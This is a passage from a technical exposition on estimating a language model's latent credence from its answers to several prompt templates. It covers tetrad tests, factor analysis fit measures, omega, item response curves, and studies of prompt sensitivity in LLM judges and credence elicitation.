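$$r_{14}r_{23} = .54 \times .56 = .3024$$

Under a one-factor model, all three products equal $\lambda_1\lambda_2\lambda_3\lambda_4$. Any two of the equalities between them imply the third, so there are two degrees of freedom.

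The idea goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In *General Intelligence* (1904), he tabulated the correlations between school subjects, pitch discrimination and musical talent at one preparatory school, and noticed that they became smaller toward the right and toward the bottom of the table (except that mathematics correlates .51 with music but only .45 with pitch discrimination). The running example has the same pattern, and a single factor would produce it, but a table can have this pattern and still fail the tetrad test. For classics, French, English and mathematics, Spearman's figures give products of .531, .523 and .469. He tested only 33 children at this school, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

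Spearman used a forerunner of the tetrad test. He took two groups of measures and divided the average correlation between the groups by the square root of the product of the average correlations within them. If the measures share only one common factor, this ratio should be about 1, and he reported an average of 1.00 over twelve pairs of groups. The ratio was lower when he used measures that closely resembled each other. Two Latin tests correlated .66, two French tests correlated .71, and the average correlation between the languages was .59, which gives a ratio of .86. It fell below 1 because the tests in each language shared something besides the common factor. Two true-or-false templates and two percentage templates could also give a ratio below 1 for this reason.

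Jöreskog reanalysed Frederic Lord's data on 649 people who took four vocabulary tests, two with generous time limits and two under heavy time pressure. The covariances he prints imply correlations between .62 and .76. A single factor would make the three tetrad products equal, but they are .506, .403 and .415. The largest is the correlation between the two slow tests multiplied by the correlation between the two fast tests, so tests of the same kind agree more than one factor allows. When Jöreskog fitted a separate factor for each kind of test, the two factors correlated .90, with a 95% confidence interval from .86 to .94. The factors are distinct but very similar, and whether to treat them as one depends on how much precision the conclusion needs.

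A failed tetrad test doesn't always show which templates are responsible. Suppose T3 and T4 correlated .57 in the running example instead of .42. The products would then be .4104, .3024 and .3024. The cause could be an extra similarity between T3 and T4, which both ask for stated confidence, or between T1 and T2, which both use token probabilities. Both explanations fit the six correlations equally well. Adding a fifth template with a different format could distinguish between the explanations. If only T3 and T4 share something extra, the tetrads for T1, T2, T3 and the new template should still hold.

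### Measures of fit

There are 210 ways to choose four templates out of ten, so checking tetrads one at a time soon becomes impractical. Jöreskog (1971) tested the whole pattern at once in *Statistical Analysis of Sets of Congeneric Tests*. *Joreskog (1971)* (Pegler, 2017) explains that Jöreskog combined the equations of the one-factor model with maximum likelihood estimation, which made it possible to test statistically whether a set of measures is congeneric.

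The method looks for the loadings and residual variances that minimise

$$F = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}S) - \ln|\Sigma^{-1}S| - p$$

Here $S$ is the observed covariance matrix and $\Sigma$ is the one the model implies. $F$ is zero if they are identical and increases as they diverge. $(N-1)F$, where $N$ is the number of propositions, follows a chi-square distribution with the model's degrees of freedom if the model is true, the sample is large, and the data are roughly normal. For the four vocabulary tests, chi-square was 36.21 with two degrees of freedom. A correct model would produce a value above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so one factor is not enough.

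This result depends on the number of people as well as on the correlations. With 100 people and the same correlations, chi-square would have been 5.5, and the test would not have rejected the model. With language models, the test is more likely to reject a model over a tiny misfit, because it is easy to run thousands of propositions. If $F$ were .001, chi-square would be about 0.5 with 500 propositions and about 20 with 20,000. Jöreskog writes that many of the models researchers consider may not be very realistic, and that any such model would be rejected with a large enough sample. He therefore recommends comparing models by how much chi-square falls when one adds parameters. He also warns that the statistic is sensitive to departures from normality, which matters here because Matta and colleagues found confidence values bunched near both ends of the scale.

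The *root mean square error of approximation*, or RMSEA, is an attempt to measure the size of the misfit rather than the evidence for it:

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\ 0)}{df\,(N-1)}}$$

Analysts often call RMSEA values below about .05 a close fit and values above .10 a poor one. The vocabulary tests have an RMSEA of .16. In the hypothetical case with 20,000 propositions it is about .02, so the misfit is statistically clear but small. RMSEA varies widely from sample to sample when the model has few degrees of freedom. With four templates and 100 propositions, a correct model would exceed .10 about 14% of the time. RMSEA also averages over the whole matrix, so with ten templates, the other 44 pairs can mask one that fits badly.

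It therefore helps to look at the *residual correlations*, the observed correlations minus those the fitted model implies. These can mislead too, because estimation spreads misfit from one correlation to others. In the example where T3 and T4 correlate .57, their correlation is .15 higher than the original loadings imply. But a least-squares fit adjusts all the loadings to accommodate it, which leaves a residual of only about .07 for T3 and T4 and gives T1 and T2, whose correlation hasn't changed, a residual of about .05.

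*Parallel analysis* uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one component, a weighted sum of the columns chosen to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. As Stanford AIMS Lab describes the procedure, which John Horn introduced in 1965, one generates random data of the same shape and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the random data would produce. The running example has eigenvalues of about 2.69, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.27. Unrelated columns would have eigenvalues near 1, so only the first factor is kept. That is correct here, but parallel analysis would also keep just one factor for the vocabulary tests, whose second eigenvalue is about 0.43. It is good at finding large, separate factors but can easily miss two factors that correlate .90, or a factor that affects only two templates.

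A more practical test is to predict data not used in the estimation. We can estimate the loadings from some of the propositions, then use new ones to predict the answer under one template from the answers under the others. If a two-factor model predicts clearly better than a one-factor model, the second factor is capturing a pattern that recurs in the new propositions. We shouldn't expect high accuracy, even from a correct model. In the running example, a perfectly correct one-factor model can explain 62% of the variance in T1 from the other templates but only 32% of the variance in T4, because most of the variance in T4 is specific to that template. Held-out prediction can also miss a second factor that is real but hardly improves the predictions, and it doesn't test whether the model holds for propositions unlike those in the study.

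New templates are a harder test than new propositions. If a fifth template measures the same factor, its correlations with T1 to T4 should be proportional to their loadings of .9, .8, .7 and .6. If its own loading is .5, the correlations should be .45, .40, .35 and .30.

Good fit also doesn't mean that the factor is important. If the templates were uncorrelated, all the tetrad products would be zero and the one-factor model would fit perfectly with loadings of zero. This matters in practice because stated and internal confidence agree only weakly, and a wrong model can still fit small correlations closely. Researchers therefore need to report the loadings along with the fit.

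### Alpha, the first component and omega

Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a high alpha is not evidence that a set of measures has one factor, though it is sometimes taken as such. The vocabulary tests have an alpha of .89, and their first component accounts for about 75% of the variance, yet the data firmly reject a one-factor model. In the running example, raising the correlation between T3 and T4 to .57 makes the one-factor model false but increases alpha from .835 to .848.

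Answers generated by language models may make this worse. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them complete workplace questionnaires. The answers tended to be too coherent and to vary too little, and the paper warns that such coherence makes internal-consistency statistics look better than the human data would justify. For a questionnaire on work engagement, the paper also compared the loadings in the models' answers with those in the human data. For 10 of the 37 models, the similarity was within the range that shuffling the questions would produce. The rows in that study are personas rather than propositions, so the figures don't carry over to a study of credence, but consistent answers could be falsely reassuring there too.

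If one factor does fit, the appropriate reliability coefficient is *omega*. Jones quotes Roderick McDonald's definition of it as the ratio of a total score's true-score variance to its total variance. For a one-factor model this is

$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum \lambda_j\right)^2}{\left(\sum \lambda_j\right)^2 + \sum \psi_j}$$

The loadings in the running example add up to 3.0 and the residual variances to 1.70, so omega is 9/10.70 = .841. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, notes that omega is never lower than alpha under this model and equals it only if all the loadings are equal. Here the difference is only .006, even though the loadings range from .6 to .9. The main benefit of omega is that calculating it requires fitting the factor model, which shows whether the model's assumptions hold.

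McDonald interprets omega as the squared correlation between the average of the observed items and the average over an unlimited domain of items that fit the same one-factor model. For prompts, that domain is the universe of admissible templates, which the investigator again has to define. Any mistake in the model also affects omega. If T3 and T4 correlate .57 because they share a response format, the fitted one-factor model gives an omega of about .85, whereas counting the format effect as error would give .82.

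### Estimating the factor for one proposition

A plain average gives every template the same weight. A factor score uses the estimated loadings to give more weight to the better indicators. If the factor and the residuals are normally distributed, the best estimate for a proposition is

$$\hat f_i = \frac{\sum_j (\lambda_j/\psi_j)\, z_{ij}}{1 + \sum_j \lambda_j^2/\psi_j}$$

The weights are proportional to the loading divided by the residual variance. Suppose the standardised answers for the Baikal proposition are those in the last row:

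| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | .9 | .8 | .7 | .6 |
| Residual variance | .19 | .36 | .51 | .64 |
| Loading / residual variance | 4.74 | 2.22 | 1.37 | 0.94 |
| Share of the weight | 51% | 24% | 15% | 10% |
| Baikal answer | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

The weighted sum of the answers is 9.03. The sum of $\lambda_j^2/\psi_j$ is 7.56, so the factor score is 9.03/8.56 = 1.05. The *posterior variance*, which measures the uncertainty left after seeing the four answers, is 1/8.56 = .117, down from 1 before seeing them. The standard deviation is therefore .34, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.39 to 1.72. With T1's earlier intercept of 0.5 and loading of 1.8, this interval corresponds to predicted probabilities from .77 to .97 under T1.

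The ratio $\lambda_j^2/\psi_j$ is the information a template contributes, and McDonald recommends using it to choose items when shortening a test. T1 contributes 4.26 of the total 7.56. With the best weights, T1 and T2 alone would have a reliability of .858, higher than the .841 for an unweighted average of all four templates.

T3 and T4 are still worth keeping, because with only two templates we could no longer test the model, and the weights are sensitive to small changes in the estimated loadings. If we estimated T1's loading as .95 instead of .90, its share of the weight would rise from 51% to 68%. The formula also counts agreement between T1 and the other templates as evidence about the factor, so if T1 and T2 agree partly because both use token probabilities, T1 will get too much weight.

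The 1 in the denominator pulls the score toward zero, the average score of the propositions in the study. Without it, the Baikal score would be 1.19. So the same four answers can produce different scores depending on which other propositions the researcher included.

Another difficulty is *factor indeterminacy*. Even if we knew the loadings exactly, infinitely many lists of factor values would satisfy the equations, because the model has five unknowns for each proposition (one factor value and four residuals) but only four answers. McDonald gives the lowest possible correlation between two such lists as $2\rho^2 - 1$, where $\rho^2$ is the share of the factor's variance that the answers explain. In the running example, $\rho^2$ is .883 and the lowest correlation is .77. Using four templates of each type, sixteen in all, would raise the lowest correlation to .94. Adding templates therefore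 makes the factor better defined as well as reducing error, as long as they all still fit the same one-factor model.

### How the choice of propositions affects the result

All these statistics depend on the set of propositions as well as the set of templates. Suppose half of the propositions are obvious truths such as "Paris is in France" and half are obvious falsehoods. Under every template, the truths have average log-odds of 3 and the falsehoods −3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Suppose also that the log-odds from different templates are uncorrelated within each group. Every pair of templates will still correlate .90 across the full set. All three tetrad products will be .81, a single factor will fit perfectly and alpha will be .97.

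This factor is real, because all the templates separate the truths from the falsehoods. But it provides no evidence that the templates agree about degrees of confidence, and we need that agreement to attribute a credence of .7 rather than .9. An analyst can check for it by fitting the model separately to the truths and to the falsehoods, and by including many propositions about which the language model is uncertain.

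Using only uncertain propositions, or only obvious truths, reduces the spread of the factor and so lowers correlations and reliability. Halving the factor's standard deviation would lower the correlation between T1 and T2 from .72 to .40 and omega from .84 to .57, without changing the variance of the errors. Lee and Harris note that the standard error of measurement depends relatively little on the group tested, so it is better than reliability for comparing studies that use different propositions.

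An irrelevant difference between rows can reverse a correlation. In one of Spearman's groups, sensory discrimination correlated −.25 with intelligence. Both were related to age, and after he corrected for age and measurement error, the correlation was +.41. He put little weight on either figure because the sample was so small. Differences in topic or sentence length could distort correlations across propositions in the same way. Spearman also found that his orderly pattern of correlations was much weaker in data from Columbia University, and he attributed this to students choosing their own subjects.

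Near-duplicate statements cause another error by inflating the sample size. "Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika" and "Lake Tanganyika is shallower than Lake Baikal" occupy two rows but are hardly two independent observations. If a researcher writes five versions of each of 200 facts and the language model treats them identically, the correlations don't change but the sample size appears to be 1,000. A chi-square of 4, which is unremarkable with two degrees of freedom, becomes 20. Standard errors are also too small. In held-out prediction, one version of a fact may be in the estimation data and another in the test data. Researchers can avoid these problems by treating all versions of a fact as one unit when they resample or split the data.

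A few extreme probabilities can dominate an analysis in log-odds. Take 100 propositions, of which 95 have unrelated log-odds under T1 and T2, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other five have a probability of .9999 under both templates, or log-odds of 9.21. Those five produce a correlation of .81 between the templates. Capping probabilities at .99 reduces it to .51, and using probabilities instead of log-odds reduces it to about .22. Lee and Harris warn that a nonlinear change of scale can lead to markedly different results, and here it would change a strong factor into a weak one. Repeating the analysis with different caps, and without the extreme propositions, is worthwhile before drawing conclusions about the number of factors.

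## How are yes/no answers, ratings and stated probabilities modelled together?

The straight-line model suits templates that produce a probability, but an analyst often sees only the text of an answer, such as the word "Yes" under T2 or a label under T4. Replacing T4's labels with midpoints assumes that the language model uses "Likely" for exactly the range the list assigns to it. Item response theory doesn't require such conversions. Each template has a *response curve*, which gives the probability of each possible answer at every value of the latent variable. All the curves share the same latent variable.

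Suppose to begin with that the latent variable is a credence, $z$, between 0 and 1.

### Yes-or-no answers

The usual curve for a yes-or-no answer is the two-parameter logistic. Writing logit for log-odds, it is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha + \beta \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where $\alpha$ is the template's intercept and $\beta$ its discrimination. If $\alpha$ = 1.4 and $\beta$ = 2, the curve gives:

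| Credence $z$ | .2 | .33 | .5 | .8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | .20 | .50 | .80 | .98 |

"Yes" and "no" are equally likely when 1.4 + 2 logit($z$) = 0, so the log-odds are −0.7 and $z$ = .33. This template leans toward "yes", since a credence of .5 produces a "yes" four times out of five.

We can also use the curve in reverse, to estimate the credence from an answer. Suppose we initially consider credences of .2, .5 and .8 equally likely, so their mean is .50. If the answer is "yes", we multiply each prior probability by the matching probability of "yes" and rescale the results to add up to 1. This gives posterior probabilities of about .10, .40 and .50, and the mean rises to .62. A "no" would have lowered it to .27. The "no" moves the estimate further because this template rarely produces one unless the credence is low.

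*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets out this curve along with a simpler and a more complex one, in the usual setting where the latent variable is a model's ability. The simpler curve, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination. The more complex one adds a floor $c$, so that even a very weak model has some chance of a correct answer:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\left(a(\theta - b)\right)$$

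For prompts, a floor could represent a tendency to answer "yes" whatever the proposition. If our template had a floor of .1, a "yes" would be slightly weaker evidence, raising the mean to .60 instead of .62.

### The equivalence with factor analysis

For yes-or-no answers, a response-curve model and a factor analysis model can be the same model. Takane and de Leeuw (1987) proved this in *On the Relationship Between Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* for the *normal ogive*, a curve that uses the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ instead of the logistic function.

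The factor-analytic version starts with an unobserved continuous response to each template, $y = cu + e$. Here $u$ is the factor, $c$ the loading, and $e$ a normally distributed residual with standard deviation $q$. The answer is "yes" if $y$ reaches a threshold $r$. Given $u$, the probability of a "yes" is the probability that the residual is at least $r - cu$, so

$$P(\text{yes} \mid u) = \Phi\left(\frac{cu - r}{q}\right) = \Phi(au + b), \qquad a = \frac{c}{q}, \quad b = -\frac{r}{q}$$

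Takane and de Leeuw showed that, with a normal-ogive curve, the item response and factor models assign the same probability to every pattern of yes/no answers, with any number of factors. They extended the proof to ordered ratings. For logistic curves the equivalence is only approximate, because the logistic distribution is similar to the normal but not identical.

Yes-or-no data contain no information about $q$, so the analyst must fix it by convention. Kamata and Bauer (2008) discuss several conventions and give formulas for converting between them. If we standardise $y$ as in the running example, loadings of .9, .8, .7 and .6 become discriminations of 2.06, 1.33, 0.98 and 0.75. Discrimination rises faster at higher loadings, so a small error in estimating a high loading causes a large error in discrimination.

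The equivalence also shows why ordinary factor analysis is unsuitable for a table of zeros and ones. If the continuous responses to T1 and T2 correlate .72 and each template yields "yes" for half the propositions, the zeros and ones correlate only .51. Unequal thresholds lower the correlation further. If two templates measure the same quantity without error, but one yields "yes" for half the propositions and the other for nine-tenths, their zeros and ones can correlate at most .33. Templates with similar thresholds would then correlate more highly, which can look like a second factor. One remedy is to estimate the correlations between the continuous responses, known as tetrachoric correlations. Software from the Personality Project does this before calculating each item's discrimination and location.

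### Ratings

Fumiko Samejima's *graded response model*, from 1969, extends the logistic curve to ordered categories. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive it from a continuous response with logistic noise. A set of increasing thresholds $\beta_1 < \beta_2 < \dots$ cuts the continuous scale into bands, and the rating depends on which band the response falls into. The probability of a rating of at least $k$ is

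$$P(Y \ge k \mid \theta) = \sigma\left(\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the discrimination, and $\theta$ can stand for logit($z$). The probability of exactly $k$ is the probability of at least $k$ minus the probability of at least $k+1$. With two categories, the model reduces to the two-parameter logistic.

For example, a template with three labels might have a discrimination of 1.5 and thresholds at log-odds of −0.5 and 1.0, which correspond to credences of .38 and .73.

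| | $z$ = .2 | $z$ = .5 | $z$ = .8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | .79 | .32 | .06 |
| "About even" | .18 | .50 | .30 |
| "Likely" | .03 | .18 | .64 |

The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced, and two templates with the same labels can have different thresholds. So one prompt may produce "About even" and another "Likely" for the same proposition, even if the credence is the same and there is no noise.

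Evidence from language models acting as judges suggests that wording can move thresholds in this way. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 judge designs, whose accuracy averaged 96.5%. Lengthening the prompt from the basic to the most detailed version reduced the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, but accuracy stayed about the same. A threshold shift would have this effect if most answers were clearly right or wrong, because it would change the verdict only on borderline answers. Consistent with this, all the judges agreed on most answers.

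### Stated probabilities

A percentage such as T3's needs a distribution that stays between 0 and 1. The Beta distribution does, and Smolin and Wilder use it in this form:

$$\text{stated probability} \mid z \sim \text{Beta}\left(z\phi,\ (1-z)\phi\right)$$

Its mean is $z$ and its variance is $z(1-z)/(1+\phi)$, so a larger $\phi$ means less scatter. With $\phi$ = 10, the standard deviation is .15 at a credence of .5 and .12 at .8.

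Suppose one proposition gets a "yes" from the first template, "75%" from the percentage template and "Likely" from the template with three labels. If the answers are independent given $z$, we can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, using the Beta density for the percentage.

| Answer | $z$ = .2 | $z$ = .5 | $z$ = .8 | Mean of $z$ after including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | .20 | .80 | .98 | .62 |
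| "75%" | .003 | .78 | 2.40 | .74 |
| "Likely" | .03 | .18 | .64 | .78 |

The result can't exceed .8 because we allowed only three credences. In practice, analysts use a continuous prior. The multiplication also assumes local independence. If that assumption fails, the model treats quirks shared by the templates as independent evidence.

Stated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are a problem here too. Under the Beta distribution with $z$ = .8 and $\phi$ = 10, an answer of "100%" has a density of zero. Smolin and Wilder replace such answers with .0001 or .9999 when they evaluate the formula. If "100%" is replaced with .995, its density is about 67 times as high under a credence of .95 as under one of .8. If it is replaced with .9999, the ratio is about 24,000. With a fixed $\phi$ this small, a single "100%" replaced with .9999 could outweigh the answers from all the other templates.

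*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) offers an alternative that doesn't require replacing scores of 0 and 1. It uses a graded response model with three categories for whether a score is 0, 1 or in between, and a Beta distribution for the scores in between. Both parts share the same latent variable and discrimination. The latent variable is a person's ability, but one could model answers of "0%" and "100%" in the same way.

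A percentage template can also have its own bias. To allow for this, the analyst sets the mean of the Beta distribution to a response curve instead of $z$. *β³-IRT* (2019) describes an early model by Noel and Dauvier in which the mean is a logistic function of $\theta - \delta$, with a separate $\delta$ for each item. That model lets some templates produce higher percentages than others but gives them all the same slope. The forecasting model also lets the slope vary.

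### How much an answer tells us

In the linear factor model, a template contributes the same amount of information about every proposition. With response curves, the amount depends on where the proposition lies. For the two-parameter logistic, the information about logit($z$) is

$$I = \beta^2 P(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the probability of "yes". Information is highest where the odds of a "yes" are even and falls toward zero where the answer is nearly certain. The next table compares the template from the first example with one that asks "Are you certain that...?". The second template also has a discrimination of 2, but its odds are even at a credence of .9.

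| Information at | $z$ = .33 | $z$ = .5 | $z$ = .8 | $z$ = .95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First template | 1.00 | .63 | .06 | .003 |
| "Are you certain?" | .01 | .05 | .55 | .60 |

The information from locally independent templates adds up, and the standard error is roughly one over the square root of the total information. But even many templates like the first would hardly distinguish a credence of .8 from one of .95. To measure high credences, an analyst should therefore include some templates that often get a "no" even for likely propositions.

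A response curve handles questions about certainty better than a simple average, which fell from .84 to .78 when it included the certainty question about Lake Baikal. After a "yes" under the first template, a "no" to "Are you certain?" lowers the mean only from .62 to .60, because a "no" is likely at most credences under the model. This works only if both questions depend on the same latent variable. If certainty were a separate quantity, a high threshold would be the wrong explanation for the "no".

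### Estimating the curves

We knew the curves in the examples, but in a study the analyst has to estimate them without knowing the credences either. If the analyst treats every credence as a separate parameter, the number of parameters grows with the number of propositions, and the usual guarantees for maximum likelihood no longer hold, as Takane and de Leeuw describe.

*Marginal likelihood* solves this by giving the credences a distribution and averaging over it. For propositions $i$ and templates $j$, the quantity to maximise is

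$$L = \prod_i \int \left[\prod_j P(x_{ij} \mid z)\right] p(z)\, dz$$

The product inside the integral is the probability of one proposition's answers at a given credence, and the integral averages it over all credences. In the first example, the three possible credences give "yes" probabilities of .20, .80 and .98, so the marginal probability of a "yes" is .66. An algorithm adjusts the intercepts and discriminations to make the observed patterns of answers as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution over credences for each proposition, as in the examples.

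Answers under a single template aren't enough to estimate both its intercept and its discrimination, because many combinations of the two would produce the same proportion of "yes" answers. Discrimination can be estimated only from how answers under different templates correlate.

According to Takane and de Leeuw, item response theory and factor analysis differ mainly in the order of calculation. Item response theory calculates the probability of each answer at a given value of the factor, then averages over the factor. Factor analysis averages first and then applies the thresholds. This order makes the probability of a complete pattern of answers very hard to compute, so factor analysts usually fit only the frequencies of single answers and pairs. Both approaches use the same model, but their estimates can differ slightly.

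### Why the scale needs an anchor

As in the linear model, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so yes-or-no answers can't show whether $z$ is a probability. Define a new variable $w$ with log-odds 0.7 higher than those of $z$. Credences of .33, .5 and .8 become .50, .67 and .89, and the curve becomes

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}) = 2 \operatorname{logit}(w)$$

This fits the answers just as well if we shift the prior and the other curves to match, but the template that leaned toward "yes" is now neutral.

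Choi and colleagues give $\theta$ the usual mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. If we converted a $\theta$ of 0 to a probability of .5, we would be assuming that the average proposition in the study has a credence of .5. Using a scale from 0 to 1 wouldn't make $\theta$ a credence either. *β³-IRT* uses that scale for ability and difficulty, partly because extreme values are easier to interpret, but its latent variable is still an ability.

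To read $z$ as a probability, the analyst needs an *anchor*, an indicator whose relation to probability is assumed in advance. Smolin and Wilder use only the stated probability as an anchor, setting its mean equal to $z$. Each yes-or-no output has its own curve, and its threshold is a point on the scale set by the stated probabilities.

The anchor depends on stated probabilities having no systematic bias. Suppose a language model doubles its log-odds when it writes a percentage, so that it reports a credence of .70 as 84% on average. The fitted $z$ will then be .84, and the other curves will adjust without loss of fit. An analyst could instead anchor on propositions with known chances, such as the claim that a ball drawn from an urn of 70 red and 30 white balls is red. But the analyst must then assume that the model's credence equals the known chance, and that its templates work the same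 way for urns as for lakes.

### PromptEval

Researchers have used response curves with prompts for other purposes. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which estimates how accurate a language model would be under each of many templates. They fix one language model and record whether it answers question $j$ correctly under template $i$:

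$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_i - \beta_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ describes how well template $i$ works and $\beta_j$ how difficult question $j$ is. The model has no discrimination parameter, so it predicts that a template that is better on one question will be better on all of them. The simplest version is the Rasch model. In other versions, $\theta_i$ depends on features of the template, such as its line breaks or a numerical representation of its text.

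To save computation, the analyst runs a small, balanced selection of template-question pairs and uses the model to predict the rest. A template's estimated accuracy combines its observed results with these predictions. Maia Polo and colleagues tested this method, PromptEval, on MMLU with 15 open models and 100 templates. It estimated the distribution of accuracy across templates well, using about as many evaluations as running two templates in full. For a typical subject, 200 evaluations (less than 1% of the total) were enough to estimate the median accurately, but the best and worst templates needed more. Most models had a gap of around ten percentage points between their best and worst templates within a subject, but the gap was relatively small when averaged over all 57 subjects.

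Neither of PromptEval's parameters is a credence. If a model confidently accepts a false proposition, PromptEval treats the question as difficult, whereas a credence model would assign the proposition a high credence $z$. PromptEval's formula also doesn't fit a template that leans toward "yes". The lean makes answers more accurate for true propositions and less accurate for false ones, but the template's parameter $\theta_i$ can only raise accuracy for both or lower it for both.

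Maia Polo and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-4o mini as a judge, with 100 versions of the judging prompt. Some versions raised the scores of all four language models it judged. An equal shift in all the scores can't change the ranking, but the ranking changed in 36% of the versions, so a prompt's effect also depended on what the judge was scoring.

### Four versions of a judge's prompt

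The study by Choi and colleagues is closer to the design for credences. They also studied language models as judges, but assigned the latent variable to the items being rated. The rows are texts or images, the columns are versions of the judging prompt, and they fit each judge separately. Their $\theta$ represents an item's quality as measured through one judge's ratings. It isn't a credence, because a coherence rating of 4 out of 5 describes a summary rather than expressing a degree of belief in a proposition.

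They tested seven judges at a temperature of zero: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama 4 models. Each prompt had four versions:

- the original
- one with typos in five words that received a lot of attention from another language model
- one with extra line breaks
- one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives

Each version had its own discrimination and thresholds, but all versions shared the same $\theta$. The judges rated news summaries, chatbot dialogue, answers to user requests, and generated or edited images on 20 criteria in total.

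Choi and colleagues consider two versions more than enough to determine $\theta$. The equivalence with factor analysis suggests that two are too few, because two columns can't determine two separate loadings unless the priors supply the extra information. Their study has four versions, so it avoids this problem.

The two main statistics are marginal reliability and prompt consistency. *Marginal reliability* is the variance of the estimated $\theta$ values divided by the sum of that variance and the average posterior variance. Values above .7 are treated as acceptable. *Prompt consistency*, $C_V$, is based on the spread of $\theta$ among items that received the same rating. The average spread is calculated for each of the four versions of the prompt, and $C_V$ is the standard deviation of these averages divided by their mean. Lower values mean more consistency, and the cutoff is .10.

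| Material | $C_V$ | Marginal reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, dialogue and answers | mostly below .30, with exceptions up to 1.08 | .34 to .94 |
| Images | .16 to 1.32 | .80 to .96 |

No judge met the standard for consistency on every criterion. Reliability was lowest, at .34 to .53, for ratings of whether a line of dialogue was understandable. That criterion had only two categories, and a yes-or-no rating gives information only near its threshold. This can't fully explain the low reliability, because another two-category criterion reached about .70 to .73. For summaries, the paper's text gives reliabilities of .81 to .94, but its table includes lower values, down to .55, all for ratings of factual consistency.

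The image tasks combined high reliability with the greatest sensitivity to prompts. Choi and colleagues interpret this to mean that the judges order images reliably once the prompt is fixed. The two results are compatible because $C_V$ measures only how much the versions of a prompt differ in precision. If a typo lowered every rating by one point, the items would still form the same groups and $C_V$ would not change. $C_V$ would be zero if all four versions were equally imprecise, and at least .40 if one had a spread of .05 and the other three had .20. McDonald's omega, which depends on how closely the ratings vary together, was between .79 and .99 for the image tasks, so the four versions still ranked the images similarly.

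The rating scales may also explain part of the contrast, since the image tasks used eleven points and the text tasks between two and five. When Choi and colleagues replaced a three-point scale for dialogue with a five-point one, reliability rose to between .90 and .95, about the same as for images. But $C_V$ stayed below .50, so a longer scale probably doesn't account for all of the sensitivity in the image tasks.

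More detailed instructions for rating dialogue usually improved consistency. Asking the judge to reason step by step brought further gains, but the effect varied by model. For GPT-4o mini, adding this request to the detailed instructions made $C_V$ worse on all five criteria.

These results all concern very small changes to a prompt. Choi and colleagues treat a fully reworded prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test, so their reliabilities don't cover the differences between T1 and T4.

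They then compared the judges with human raters. One measure is the distance in $\theta$ between items with the highest and lowest ratings, divided by the same distance for humans. This ratio was above 1 in almost every case and reached 4.40 for one image criterion, which they interpret as the judge amplifying differences in quality. But if each scale has its own standard deviation of 1, a judge that gives its highest and lowest ratings only to a few exceptional images will have a large distance anyway. The ratio would then partly reflect how often the judge uses the ends of the scale.

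Simple correlations avoid this problem. For text, most correlations between the judges' ratings and human ratings were between .2 and .6. For images, they ranged from −.25 to .22, even though reliability was never below .80. The judges were measuring some property of the images quite precisely, but it had little to do with quality as human raters saw it.

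## Did one latent belief explain the answers to sixteen different prompts?

When Choi and colleagues fitted response curves to several versions of a prompt, the latent variable was the quality of a text or image. Smolin and Wilder fitted similar curves to answers about whether something is true, so their latent variable is more plausibly a credence. They start from the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behavior by treating it as a roughly rational agent that holds them. If a language model has a degree of belief in this sense, we should be able to infer it from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the others.

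### The cases and the prompts

The rows of their data are cases, each consisting of some evidence and a yes-or-no fact that the evidence doesn't settle. There are 500 cases in each of three domains:

- profiles of patients from a US national health survey, where the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease
- transcripts of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, where the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf
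- materials from social science survey experiments, where the unknown is whether the average response is higher in condition A than in condition B

Each domain has sixteen prompts. These are the versions for kidney disease:

| Type of prompt | Number | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Write a number from 0 to 1 |
| Verbal rating | 1 | Pick one of five labels, from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely" |
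| Probability range | 1 | Pick one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3% |
| Costs | 4 | Screen or not, if missing the disease is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as needless screening |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that gains 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and otherwise loses 1 |

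The threshold, cost and betting prompts describe the same four decisions in different words. Suppose the patient has the disease with probability $p$, and a bet gains $r$ points if the disease is present and loses 1 point otherwise. The bet's expected gain is $pr - (1-p)$, which is positive when $p > 1/(r+1)$. For $r = 4$, this threshold is 20%. The same calculation gives a threshold of 20% when missing the disease is four times as bad as needless screening. An agent that decides only by the expected result should therefore answer all three versions the same way.

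Smolin and Wilder tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, and each model answered each prompt once per case at a temperature of 1.

### How they fitted and tested the model

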